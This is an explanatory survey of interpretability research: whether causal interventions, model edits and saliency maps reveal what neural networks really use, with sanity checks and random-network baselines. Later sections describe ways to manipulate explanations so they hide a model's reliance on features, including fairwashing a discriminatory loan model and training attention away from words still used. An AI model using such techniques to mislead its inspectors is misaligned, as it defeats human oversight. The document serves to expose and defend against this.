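A positive result can mislead too, because an intervention may put the model into a state that no ordinary input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show with simple geometry how this happens. Suppose a network's ordinary vectors have two entries, all lie within a circle of radius 1, and include (1, 0) and (0, 1). Copying the first entry of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle.

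Grant and colleagues found such departures when they applied three common methods to real models. Some are harmless, because later layers don't respond to the unusual part of the vector. Others could produce the expected answer through a path that the model never uses on ordinary inputs. The researcher would then mistake that path for the model's normal mechanism.

To test how well researchers could detect such cases, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden paths to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The paths were inactive on every test prompt, so the models answered as before. Liu and Chen could switch the paths off to tell which successful interventions depended on them.

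One method they tested, distributed alignment search, uses training to find the part of an internal vector that produces the expected answer when replaced. In one task, the model should continue prompts such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he". When the hidden paths showed up as unusual activity in single neurons, 81% to 100% of the method's successes in this task came mostly through those paths. An optimised search can exploit any route that works, whether or not the model normally uses it.

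Two common measures of how far the altered vector lay from ordinary ones were worse than chance at identifying these cases. Liu and Chen had more success with a test that restricts later neurons to their normal ranges and checks how much of the effect disappears. The test still often missed paths in which every neuron stayed within its normal range but the combination was unusual.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on unusual activity in later neurons. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one test of subject–verb agreement, where the researchers had deliberately excluded the parts of the vector most likely to carry the genuine information. The problem seems rare in the older models, at least in the form this test can detect, but a flexible search in the wrong parts of the vector can produce it.

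Kamath and colleagues' steering has some of the same risk, because it sets features to values they might not take in ordinary text. Their results show that the features can control the answer, but are less conclusive about how much the model relies on each feature without steering.

### Where a fact is and where an edit works

If interventions identify where a model carries a fact, that should also be a good place to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, could output correctly.

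They located the facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. The model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" with a probability of 0.923. When the researchers add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", the probability falls to 0.001. They then copy internal values from the normal run into the noisy run, one group of neighbouring layers at a time, and measure the recovery:

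tracing effect = (restored probability − noisy probability) / (normal probability − noisy probability)

If the copied values raised the probability to 0.462, the tracing effect would be 0.5.

The researchers then edited the model's weights, one layer at a time, to make it give a false answer. The main editing method, ROME, had originally targeted layer 6 because causal tracing showed strong effects there on average. For individual facts, however, edits at layer 6 were slightly less successful when the tracing effect there was stronger (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

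The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and causal tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

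These results do not show that causal tracing gave the wrong locations. Tracing measures where the model carries information about a fact as it processes a prompt, whereas an edit tests where new weights can override that information. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, though only some do. Causal tracing also helped show that the last word of the subject's name matters, and ROME works better on average when it targets that word.

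The results show that a successful edit is poor evidence of where the model normally stores a fact. They come from short English prompts about simple facts and from models no larger than GPT-J, so this might not hold for other kinds of knowledge or in larger models.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with attention heads. Earlier researchers had located truthfulness in 16 of a model's 1,024 heads, because those heads' internal values best distinguished true answers from false ones. A simple edit to those heads made the model more truthful, while the same kind of edit to random heads often had no noticeable effect. This looked like strong evidence that truthfulness was located in the 16 heads.

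Wang and Veitch then searched for the best edit at each set of heads. Random sets often worked as well as the original 16, and both worked almost as well as retraining the whole model. Five of 24 single heads chosen at random were as effective, and none of the five was good at distinguishing true answers from false ones. The simple edit had given the original heads an advantage partly because it used the measurements that had identified them.

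Researchers who use an edit as evidence for a location therefore need to compare it with equally good edits elsewhere. Patching is less open to this problem when it uses only values that the model computed on similar inputs, because the researcher isn't training a new way to produce the answer. Even then, a patch that changes the answer shows only that the location can control it, and other locations might control it equally well.

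### Beyond the prompts studied

Even a well-tested path may apply to only one way of phrasing a task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compares the circuits that GPT-2 small uses for subject–verb agreement on different sentence templates. A circuit is a set of connected components that together reproduce a behaviour. The templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost nothing in common, though circuits within each group overlapped substantially. That overlap makes it unlikely that the differences between groups were only noise in the search for circuits.

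Some of the variation does come from researchers' choices. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that common measures of circuit faithfulness also change with the details of the evaluation. A claim about a mechanism therefore needs testing on new wordings and with more than one measure. It also needs a comparison with random networks, since causal analyses can find apparent structure in those too.

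Researchers have done some of this testing on Kamath and colleagues' cases. The heads that checked whether a colour matched a banana also responded differently to "18+5=23" and "18+6=23", so their role extends beyond colours. Luger and colleagues found that the head that selected multiple-choice answers also has a wider role in ordinary text.

The evidence from the "Sally" prompt is more limited. The prompt mentions only one aunt, so it can't show how the heads would choose between two. Kamath and colleagues expect the model to prefer the most recent name, but they left the effect of position for later work.

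## Whether the maps depend on the trained model

A network's weights hold everything it learned in training. An untrained network with the same layers has random weights. If a saliency method draws nearly the same map for both networks, the map can't show what the trained one learned. Rudin's two husky maps could also have looked alike because the method responded to little except the photograph.

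### Two tests with randomness

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two sanity checks, tests that a method must pass for its maps to reflect the model at all.

In the first check, the researchers randomized the model's weights and drew the map again. In the cascading version, they randomized the layers one after another, from the output back to the input, leaving each one random. For Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, they did this in 17 steps and drew a new map at each step. In the layer-by-layer version, they randomized a single layer and kept the learned weights everywhere else, to find out which layers a map depends on. They also tested small networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

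The second check shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network on them. The labels no longer have anything to do with the pictures, so the network can only memorize them. Adebayo and colleagues trained such networks to more than 95% accuracy on the shuffled labels, though on new images the networks did no better than guessing. They then compared the maps from these networks with maps from networks trained on the true labels. If a map of a CT scan stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map could not explain how the scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

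The comparison used four measures. Two were rank correlations between the maps' pixel scores, one keeping the plus and minus signs and one ignoring them. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images, and the fourth compared the directions of the edges in the two maps.

| Method | How it produces a map | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel | Map changes |
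| Grad-CAM | Finds influential regions in the last convolutional layer | Map changes |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient × input | Multiply gradients by the input | Signs change early, but the object stays visible |
| Guided Backpropagation | Computes a gradient but discards negative values at every ReLU | Almost no change |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies the Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation maps | Almost no change |

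The gradient and Grad-CAM also passed the test with shuffled labels. Guided Backpropagation maps changed in that test but still marked most of the digit as relevant, so a person could easily have accepted them.

The result for the two methods in the middle depends on whether the comparison includes the signs. In this invented example, an image has four pixels, and the random gradient differs from the trained one only in its signs:

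| Brightness | Trained gradient | Random gradient | Trained product | Random product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | −1 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 1 | −1 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| 0.9 | −1 | −1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

The two maps are identical when the signs of the scores are ignored, with a rank correlation of 1, but the correlation is only 0.2 when the signs are included. Heat maps that show only the size of each score would hide this difference, and the bright pixels would stand out in both.

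### Why a failing map can persuade

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. The detector uses no network or training data, yet its output looked strikingly similar to some saliency maps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation.

A very small network shows how this can happen. Suppose it slides a 3 × 3 filter w over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Away from the border, the gradient at pixel (i, j) is

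Σₖ Σₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ wₖₗ

where k and l run from −1 to 1, and a is 1 where the filter's output is positive and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform area such as clear sky, the nine values of a are the same around every pixel, so the gradient is the same too. At an edge, the pattern of ones and zeros changes, and so does the gradient. This happens with random filters as well as trained ones. In this tiny network even the plain gradient traces edges, although it passed the tests on deep networks. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen when a network has many such layers.

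A map of the edges in a photograph of a bird will outline the bird. Someone who expects the network to have recognised the bird will see the outline as confirmation.

### Tasks on which both methods pass

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that even a perfectly accurate method can draw similar maps for a trained network and a random one. For example, a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A trained network should use the digit, and a random network may also respond to it because there is nothing else to respond to. Many ImageNet photographs have the same problem because they show one centred object.

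They therefore built tasks in which a trained network should respond to only part of the picture. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to images of digits. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape, both to 99% accuracy. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name whichever one belonged to a chosen group of five categories, to about 77% accuracy.

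In Yona and Greenfeld's examples, plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, while the maps for random networks highlighted both objects. They concluded that these tests give no reason to prefer the gradient to Guided Backpropagation, and that the sanity check may be too weak to distinguish good methods from bad ones.

The results are example maps rather than similarity scores, so they don't establish how often Guided Backpropagation works. But two networks with the same design produced different maps for the same input, so the method must depend on the weights in at least some cases. The original finding still matters for ordinary photographs. If a method would draw the same outline for an untrained network, the outline isn't evidence of what the trained network learned, even if the method responds to the weights on other tasks.

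### Why part of a map should stay the same

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) begins with a conflict between two kinds of test. Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that exposed the copyright notice, did worse than gradients when the researchers randomized weights. But blurring the regions these two methods ranked highest affected the prediction more than blurring the regions gradients ranked highest. Binder and several of his colleagues had helped develop relevance propagation, so they had an interest in the outcome, but their two main arguments don't depend on it.

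The first concerns noise. For two patches A and B, one of the factors in the SSIM formula is

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where σ_AB is the covariance between the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C₂ is a small constant. If a method ignores the network and fills each map with fresh random noise, the expected covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. The method would get an almost perfect score for changing when the weights change. Gradients in deep networks are themselves noisy, which may partly explain why they do so well.

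The other argument is that cascading randomization leaves much of the network intact, at least in its early steps. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't respond to it either, whatever their weights. A faithful map should therefore leave the lake dark both before and after randomization. Large internal values also tend to remain influential. Suppose one group of values is at least ten times as large as another group with the same number of values, and the next layer has random weights. Binder and colleagues' result implies that the small values have at most about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the large ones.

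Many networks also have skip connections, which copy values past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of ResNet-34, which has these connections, its scores for the 1,000 categories remained strongly correlated with the original ones. The network still did much of what it had done before, so a faithful map should have stayed similar.

Binder and colleagues accept that changing a model's parameters should change its explanation, but they object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. They recommend using the score only to decide whether randomization has an effect. Sarpong and Commey call the checks necessary but not sufficient. The checks aren't sufficient because pure noise passes them. A method must depend on the learned weights to explain what the model learned, but failing a check by producing a similar map after one kind of randomization, on one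 task, doesn't prove that the method ignores those weights.

### Recent checks on image models

Some researchers have changed their practice because of this criticism. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports the randomization test with rank correlations and edge directions but leaves out SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues.

The choice of measure can still reverse the result. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested maps from a vision transformer that classifies medical images. After full randomization, the patch rankings in the model's built-in maps correlated negatively with those in the originals, and the top tenth of patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give (0.10). Yet the maps' cosine similarity with the originals was 0.963, which on its own would suggest that they don't depend on the trained model. The maps were smooth and had no negative values, so their cosine similarity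 would have been high almost regardless of where they were brightest.

The number of layers randomized also matters. *FedXCrop* (2026) used 40 pictures of apple leaves to study a network that detects crop diseases. The table gives rank correlations with the original map. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many slightly noisy copies of an image.

| Layers randomized | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
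| Classifier only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Classifier and last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Classifier and last five feature blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

The paper concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails, because much of its map comes from simple image structure that doesn't depend on what the classifier learned. If Binder and colleagues are right, the first two rows may count less against SmoothGrad, since the lower layers still had their learned weights and some similarity was to be expected. The last row is harder to dispute, and in that row SmoothGrad's correlation was not much higher than Grad-CAM's.

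Newer designs have also passed the randomization test. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) shows attention-based maps breaking down as the researchers randomize a transformer's attention layers. In *READ* (2026), randomizing the weights of video classifiers substantially changed the maps from every attribution method tested. The control, a map that always highlights the centre of the picture, kept a correlation of 1.00 with its original. Such a map can still score well for finding objects, which are often in the centre, so good localization doesn't show that a map depends on the model.

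*CREG* (2026) tested attribution maps from vision-language models on questions about where one object is relative to another, such as whether a cup is to the left of a plate. It randomized the point from which direction was measured, rather than the model's weights. If a map reflected the relation between the objects, the highlighted areas should indicate the direction better when measured from the plate than from a random point. Measuring from the true reference point gave no advantage. The test can't show whether the maps depend on training, but it counts against using them as evidence that the model worked out the direction from the reference object.

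### The dead salmon

Untrained networks can produce convincing findings with other methods too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a neuroscience experiment in which Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling (*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, 2009).

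The scanner divides the volume it measures into small cubes called voxels. The researchers tested 8,064 of them for a change in signal while the photographs were on display. Sixteen passed a threshold of p < 0.001, and several formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. At that threshold, about eight would pass by chance on average. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, none passed, even at much looser thresholds.

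*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis of a system that lacks the relevant mechanism still produces an explanation. In one of the paper's experiments, a BERT model with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Several directions in the model's internal values correlated with whether the review was positive, at p < 0.05.

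A correction for multiple tests would remove that result, as it did for the salmon. Other cases are more difficult because the effect is real but doesn't come from training. In probing, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from a model's internal values. A probe can succeed even on a random network, which usually gives "awful" a different vector from "superb", so the probe can learn which vectors go with bad reviews. Its accuracy can be far better than guessing on any number of sentences, and no statistical correction would remove that effect. Researchers may therefore be wrong to conclude from a probe's success that the model has learned the concept.

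### Random networks as a baseline

The remedy proposed in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is to run the same analysis on many random networks and compare the results. With B random networks, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (B + 1)

If 7 of 100 random networks matched the trained model, p would be 8/101, or about 0.08. The researchers ran this test on three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each.

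| What the probe predicts | Model | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | Every layer does better | No layer is significantly better |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Performance peaks in the middle layers | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia, 160 million parameters | Even the initial word vectors do much better | The final layers are significantly better |

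To test the location results, the researchers randomized the transformer's layers but kept its learned word vectors. Those vectors alone let the probe account for about 45% of the variation in location, and the later layers of the trained model improved on this random baseline. The comparison separates what the layers added from what the word vectors already contained. For sentiment, we can't use this probe, trained on 1,000 sentences, to distinguish what BERT learned from what any network would preserve about the words, though BERT may still represent sentiment.

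Sparse autoencoders, which Kamath and colleagues used to split attention scores into features, have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized copies. A language model described each feature from examples, and the researchers scored how well the description predicted when the feature was active. The scores for trained and randomized models were similar in many settings, especially for the larger models. As a control, the researchers replaced each word's vector in the trained model with new random noise every time the word appeared. The scores fell almost to chance, which showed that the method could produce low scores.

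However, features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. A score for how well a description fits a feature can't capture this difference, because a description like "the word 'Tuesday'" may fit a simple feature perfectly.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and made parts of the autoencoder random instead. In their best baseline, the feature directions started at random and could move only a limited distance during training. It scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan. A fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90 and 0.72. When the researchers kept the random directions completely fixed, the editing score fell to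 between 0.57 and 0.62. That is still high for random directions, so a successful edit alone is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

A method can pass this kind of test on language models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for interpretable features in the individual dimensions of a model's internal vectors. None of 175 candidate features reached the required score on versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B with random weights, though 11 did on a random Mistral 7B. A search without predefined candidates found no features in the random Qwen and Gemma models and one in the random Mistral, which grouped unrelated words such as "itched" and "installed".

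### Causal analyses of random networks

Experiments that intervene on a model still need a baseline. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. The researcher trains a function, called an alignment map, that translates the network's internal values into the algorithm's variables. The researcher then replaces the value of one variable with its value from another input and counts how often the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts.

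Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted alignment map can match any network to any algorithm. They also tested language models with random weights on the task that Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2 small, where the model has to choose between "Mary" and "John". A random model can't do this task, but with a sufficiently flexible map, the interventions still produced the predicted output 100% of the time, because the map supplied the structure that the network lacked.

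The proof doesn't apply if the map has to be linear, which is the usual choice. Requiring a linear map is reasonable only if networks store the relevant information linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always. Wang and colleagues' experiments replaced heads' outputs directly, without training a map, so this result doesn't undermine them.

### Choosing the alternative

A fully random network is one possible baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists networks with one random block, partly trained networks, shuffled labels and random rotations of the internal values. Each tests a different alternative explanation. A random block can show whether a finding depends on what that block learned, and a partly trained network can show when in training the finding appears. Several of these baselines require no retraining, and 20 random networks are enough for a p-value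 below 0.05.

The paper describes beating a random network as a low bar. It identifies a larger problem, which is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same trained network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough for every candidate explanation to be listed. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could pass the causal tests. A comparison with random networks can't distinguish between two explanations that both depend on training. Distinguishing between them requires an intervention for which they predict different outputs.

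## Whether a map can be changed while the answers stay the same

A map can depend on what a network learned and still mislead, because someone may have chosen what it shows. Since 2019, researchers have made maps show what they wanted while the model's answers stayed almost the same. Some slightly altered the input, some altered the model, and some trained a model to keep its attention weights off words it still uses. The manipulated methods include Grad-CAM, which passes the randomization tests.

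### Two models with the same answers

Suppose a model has two inputs, x and y, and y is 0 in all real data. Compare two possible models:

f(x, y) = x

g(x, y) = x + 100y

Suppose y is 0 in every real input. Then f(x, y) = x and g(x, y) = x + 100y give the same answer on every real input. The gradient of f is (1, 0), so its map marks only x. The gradient of g is (1, 100), so its map makes y look a hundred times as important as x, although y has never affected an answer.

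Both maps measure sensitivity correctly. If y rose to 0.01, g's output would rise by 1 and f's would stay the same. But no real input has a y of 0.01, so most of g's gradient describes inputs the model never receives. No amount of test data can distinguish the two models. Ordinary training can't either, because it changes the weight on y only in response to examples where y isn't 0. That weight therefore keeps its random starting value unless training also penalises large weights.

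Few datasets have an input that is always 0, but many have inputs that depend on each other. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, imagine a bank that scores loan applicants as

0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income

where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women. The gradient exposes the discrimination. The bank then adds a third input, taxes, which are always 40% of income. Since 0.4 × income − taxes is 0 for every applicant, the bank can add 1,000 times that quantity without changing a single decision:

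0.9 × gender + 400.1 × income − 1,000 × taxes

A map of this model highlights the two financial inputs, and gender seems hardly to matter.

Anyone able to query the model could still find the discrimination. Changing an applicant's gender from −1 to 1 adds 1.8 to the score in both versions. Raising income by 1 and taxes by 0.4 adds 0.1 in both. Raising income by 1 without changing taxes would add 400.1 in the new version, but no real applicant could have that combination of income and taxes.

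### Altered models

Photographs have the same property on a larger scale. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, so researchers generally assume that natural images fill only a thin part of the space of possible images. This part is called the data manifold. A model's answers on real images determine how its output changes along the manifold, but not how it changes in directions that lead off it. Those directions are far more numerous and can dominate a gradient map.

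Anders and colleagues proved how much freedom this leaves. Suppose the data vary in d independent directions within a space of D inputs. For any model and any target map, suitably scaled, there is another model that gives identical answers on the data and whose gradient map satisfies

mean squared difference from the target ≤ d/D

For images with 1,024 pixels that vary in only 10 directions, the limit is about 0.01. The proof doesn't show that training can produce such a model, so the researchers also trained some networks to classify digits, clothing and small photographs. These networks produced maps shaped like the number 42, and their accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent.

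In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) had already altered three large ImageNet classifiers. In some versions, the maps highlighted the frame of the picture regardless of where the object was. In others, the maps for "African elephant" and "fire engine" changed places in pictures that contained both. The table gives the percentage of maps that changed as intended, judged by thresholds the researchers set. LRP stands for layer-wise relevance propagation.

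| Network | Grad-CAM, moved to frame | LRP, moved to frame | Grad-CAM, swapped (elephant / fire engine) | LRP, swapped (elephant / fire engine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 89.2 | 87.5 | 1.0 / 70.0 | 94.5 / 95.0 |
| ResNet50 | 97.3 | 83.2 | 76.0 / 87.5 | 34.0 / 31.5 |
| DenseNet121 | 81.8 | 26.6 | 4.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

Moving the maps to an uninformative place usually worked, but the success of swapping them depended heavily on the network. Accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points, or about 1 point when any of the network's five best guesses could count as correct.

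The new maps would be accurate if the altered networks had started to use the frame. Heo and colleagues tested this possibility on one DenseNet121 whose Grad-CAM maps they had moved off the regions that originally scored highest. When they disturbed parts of 10,000 images in the order given by the original maps, the altered network's predictions worsened almost exactly as much as the original network's. Disturbing the parts that the new maps ranked highest worsened predictions less than disturbing random parts. This network, at least, still relied on much the same regions as before, and its new maps were wrong.

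Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, obtained similar results with text. They altered BERT models so that a part with almost no influence on the predictions dominated the gradients. The altered models gave the same answers as the originals for 99% of film reviews and for 98% of sentence pairs, where the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from the other. The table shows how often the first word, their chosen false target, got the highest score.

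| Method | Reviews, original | Reviews, altered | Sentence pairs, original | Sentence pairs, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 8.3% | 99.5% | 0.6% | 98.3% |
| SmoothGrad | 7.9% | 98.3% | 1.1% | 97.1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.2% | 2.8% | 0.3% | 2.5% |

Integrated Gradients was the hardest method to manipulate. Wang and colleagues point out that it gives equal scores to any two models that agree on all inputs, and that their altered models came close to agreeing with the originals. That can't be the whole reason, because plain gradients have the same property. Completeness probably helps too, because a part of the model whose output hardly varies can add little to the total, even if its gradient is steep at one point.

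This resistance has limits. When the researchers also weakened the original model's gradients, the first word got the highest Integrated Gradients score in 47.8% of reviews, but in only 5.6% of sentence pairs. Anders and colleagues also manipulated Integrated Gradients maps of images.

### Altered images

Researchers can also change a map without changing the model. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made barely visible changes to photographs so that the maps resembled whatever target they chose. In one example, a picture of a dog produced the map of a cat. In another, the map contained text stating that it had been manipulated.

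They tested six methods on 100 images each, including plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. The network's classification never changed, and the median change in its output was around 0.001. They got similar results on three other networks.

The explanation again lies in geometry, but it doesn't require thin data. In networks built from ReLUs, as Sarpong and Commey note, the output is made of flat pieces and the gradient is constant on each piece. The gradient can therefore jump where two pieces meet, even though the output doesn't. The function max(x, y), which returns the larger of two numbers, is a simple case:

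| Input | Output | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (1.00, 0.99) | 1.00 | (1, 0) |
| (0.99, 1.00) | 1.00 | (0, 1) |

A change of 0.01 in each number leaves the output the same and moves all the importance from x to y.

On a graph, the points where max(x, y) equals 1 form a line with a sharp corner. The gradient is always perpendicular to such a line of equal output, so it turns wherever the line bends. For a smooth network, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that

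change in map ≤ largest curvature × distance moved

where the map is the gradient scaled to length 1, and the distance follows the surface of equal output. At a corner, the curvature has no upper limit. If the surface is strongly folded, two nearly identical images can also be far apart along it, which gives the map more room to change.

Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, found a weaker version of the effect in CLIP, a family of vision-language models that match images with text. They made small changes to images from three collections, and no predicted probability moved by more than 0.004. They compared the most highlighted patches before and after the changes, measuring overlap as the number of patches in both maps divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.45 to 0.55 on ImageNet, 0.56 to 0.61 on MS-COCO and 0.73 to 0.87 on Flickr30k.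 An overlap of 0.5 means that two-thirds of the highlighted patches stayed the same, so these maps changed substantially but rarely highlighted a completely different part of the image.

These maps also work differently from gradients. They compare a description with a separate vector for each patch, while CLIP makes its prediction from one vector for the whole image. A change can affect the patch vectors much more than the vector that determines the answer.

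### Attention moved off words the model still uses

In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained text models to give very little attention to chosen words. The trained models computed these weights themselves, unlike the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found after training. Pruthi and colleagues chose tasks in which the model needed those words, and confirmed this by removing them.

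| Task for a recurrent network | Accuracy without the words | Normal accuracy | Accuracy after manipulation | Attention to the words, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician or surgeon, from a biography | 93.3% | 96.4% | 96.4% | 50.3%, then 0.08% |
| Gender, from a biography labelled by its pronouns | 63.3% | 100% | 100% | 96.8%, then under 0.000001% |

The second row is the clearer evidence, because without the pronouns the network got more than a third of its predictions wrong. BERT models gave similar results.

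Information from the pronouns still reached the output, by routes that other researchers had described in studies of unmanipulated models. In the recurrent network, neighbouring positions already held this information before attention was applied. Even when Pruthi and colleagues set the attention to the pronouns to zero, the network got more than 99% of genders right. A simpler model processes each word separately, so it had no such route. Instead, its vectors for the pronouns became much longer, which compensated for their small weights.

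Pruthi and colleagues then showed three graduate students 50 biographies for each of three sets of attention weights, along with predictions of whether the person was a physician or a surgeon. All the models relied on gender. The students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw normal attention, but none when they saw the manipulated attention. Yet on a scale from 1 to 4, they rated the manipulated highlights 2.67 as a guide to the model's reasons, close to the 3.00 they gave the normal ones.

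The third set came from a network trained, as in Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiment, to attend as differently as possible from the original. Its maps usually highlighted a single uninformative word, and the students gave them the lowest possible rating, 1.00. The students could recognise an implausible map, but they could not tell when a plausible one left something out. Only three students rated the maps, although they agreed almost perfectly.

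### What smoothing and projection restore

Dombrowski and colleagues propose computing the map from a smoothed copy of the network, with gentle curves in place of corners. In the max(x, y) example, smoothing can turn both gradients into roughly (0.5, 0.5), so the small change to the input no longer matters. The smoothed maps recovered the original explanations for all six methods and were much harder to manipulate directly. SmoothGrad, which uses many noisy copies of the input, had a similar effect but needed more computation. Smoothing loses some local accuracy, since max(x, y) depends on only one of its inputs at each of those two points.

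Smoothing doesn't change the gradient of x + 100y, which is (1, 100) everywhere. This may be why SmoothGrad failed on Wang and colleagues' altered text models. It did better in one of Heo and colleagues' experiments, where the network lost about 10 percentage points of top-five accuracy before the SmoothGrad maps looked convincingly wrong.

Anders and colleagues propose projecting the gradient, which removes the part that points away from the data. In the two-variable example, real inputs vary only in x, so projection turns (1, 100) into (1, 0), and the two models get the same map. The projected maps of their original and altered image classifiers also looked alike, and were considerably harder to manipulate. But projection wouldn't help with max(x, y) if real data varied freely in both inputs.

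Projection also requires an estimate of the directions in which real data vary. For a collection of small photographs, the estimate took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and Anders and colleagues describe it as computationally demanding and challenging for ImageNet. A projected map leaves out how the model would respond to unusual inputs. If y stopped being 0 after the model went into use, the discarded part of the gradient would matter.

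### Models nobody manipulated

The freedom that makes this manipulation possible also exists in ordinary networks, although a developer is very unlikely to train one whose maps show "42" by accident. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves that standard training of two-layer networks on data that lie in a flat, low-dimensional subspace leaves large gradients in directions that lead out of that subspace. Smaller starting weights, or a penalty on large weights, can reduce these gradients, as in the two-variable example.

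Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured how much of a map lies along the data:

length of the part along the data / length of the whole map

The score is 1 for x and about 0.01 for x + 100y. For the small images of digits, a random map would average about 0.1. On all six image datasets tested, plain gradients scored above the random level but well below 1. Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and gradient × input always scored higher than plain gradients. High accuracy on new images didn't guarantee a high score, and under standard training the score fell as the network fitted its labels more closely. Training on deliberately perturbed images raised it.

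An unmanipulated map is therefore likely to contain a lot of noise from directions that training left undetermined. This noise makes the map harder to read, but nobody has arranged it to hide a particular input.

### Who supplies the map

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, such as debugging, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refused loan to a customer who may challenge it. Developers who study their own model want to find its faults. They can follow up a suspicious map by editing the input, as the researchers did with the copyright notice, and a misleading map mostly wastes their time. The risk is greater if someone else supplied the model or the images.

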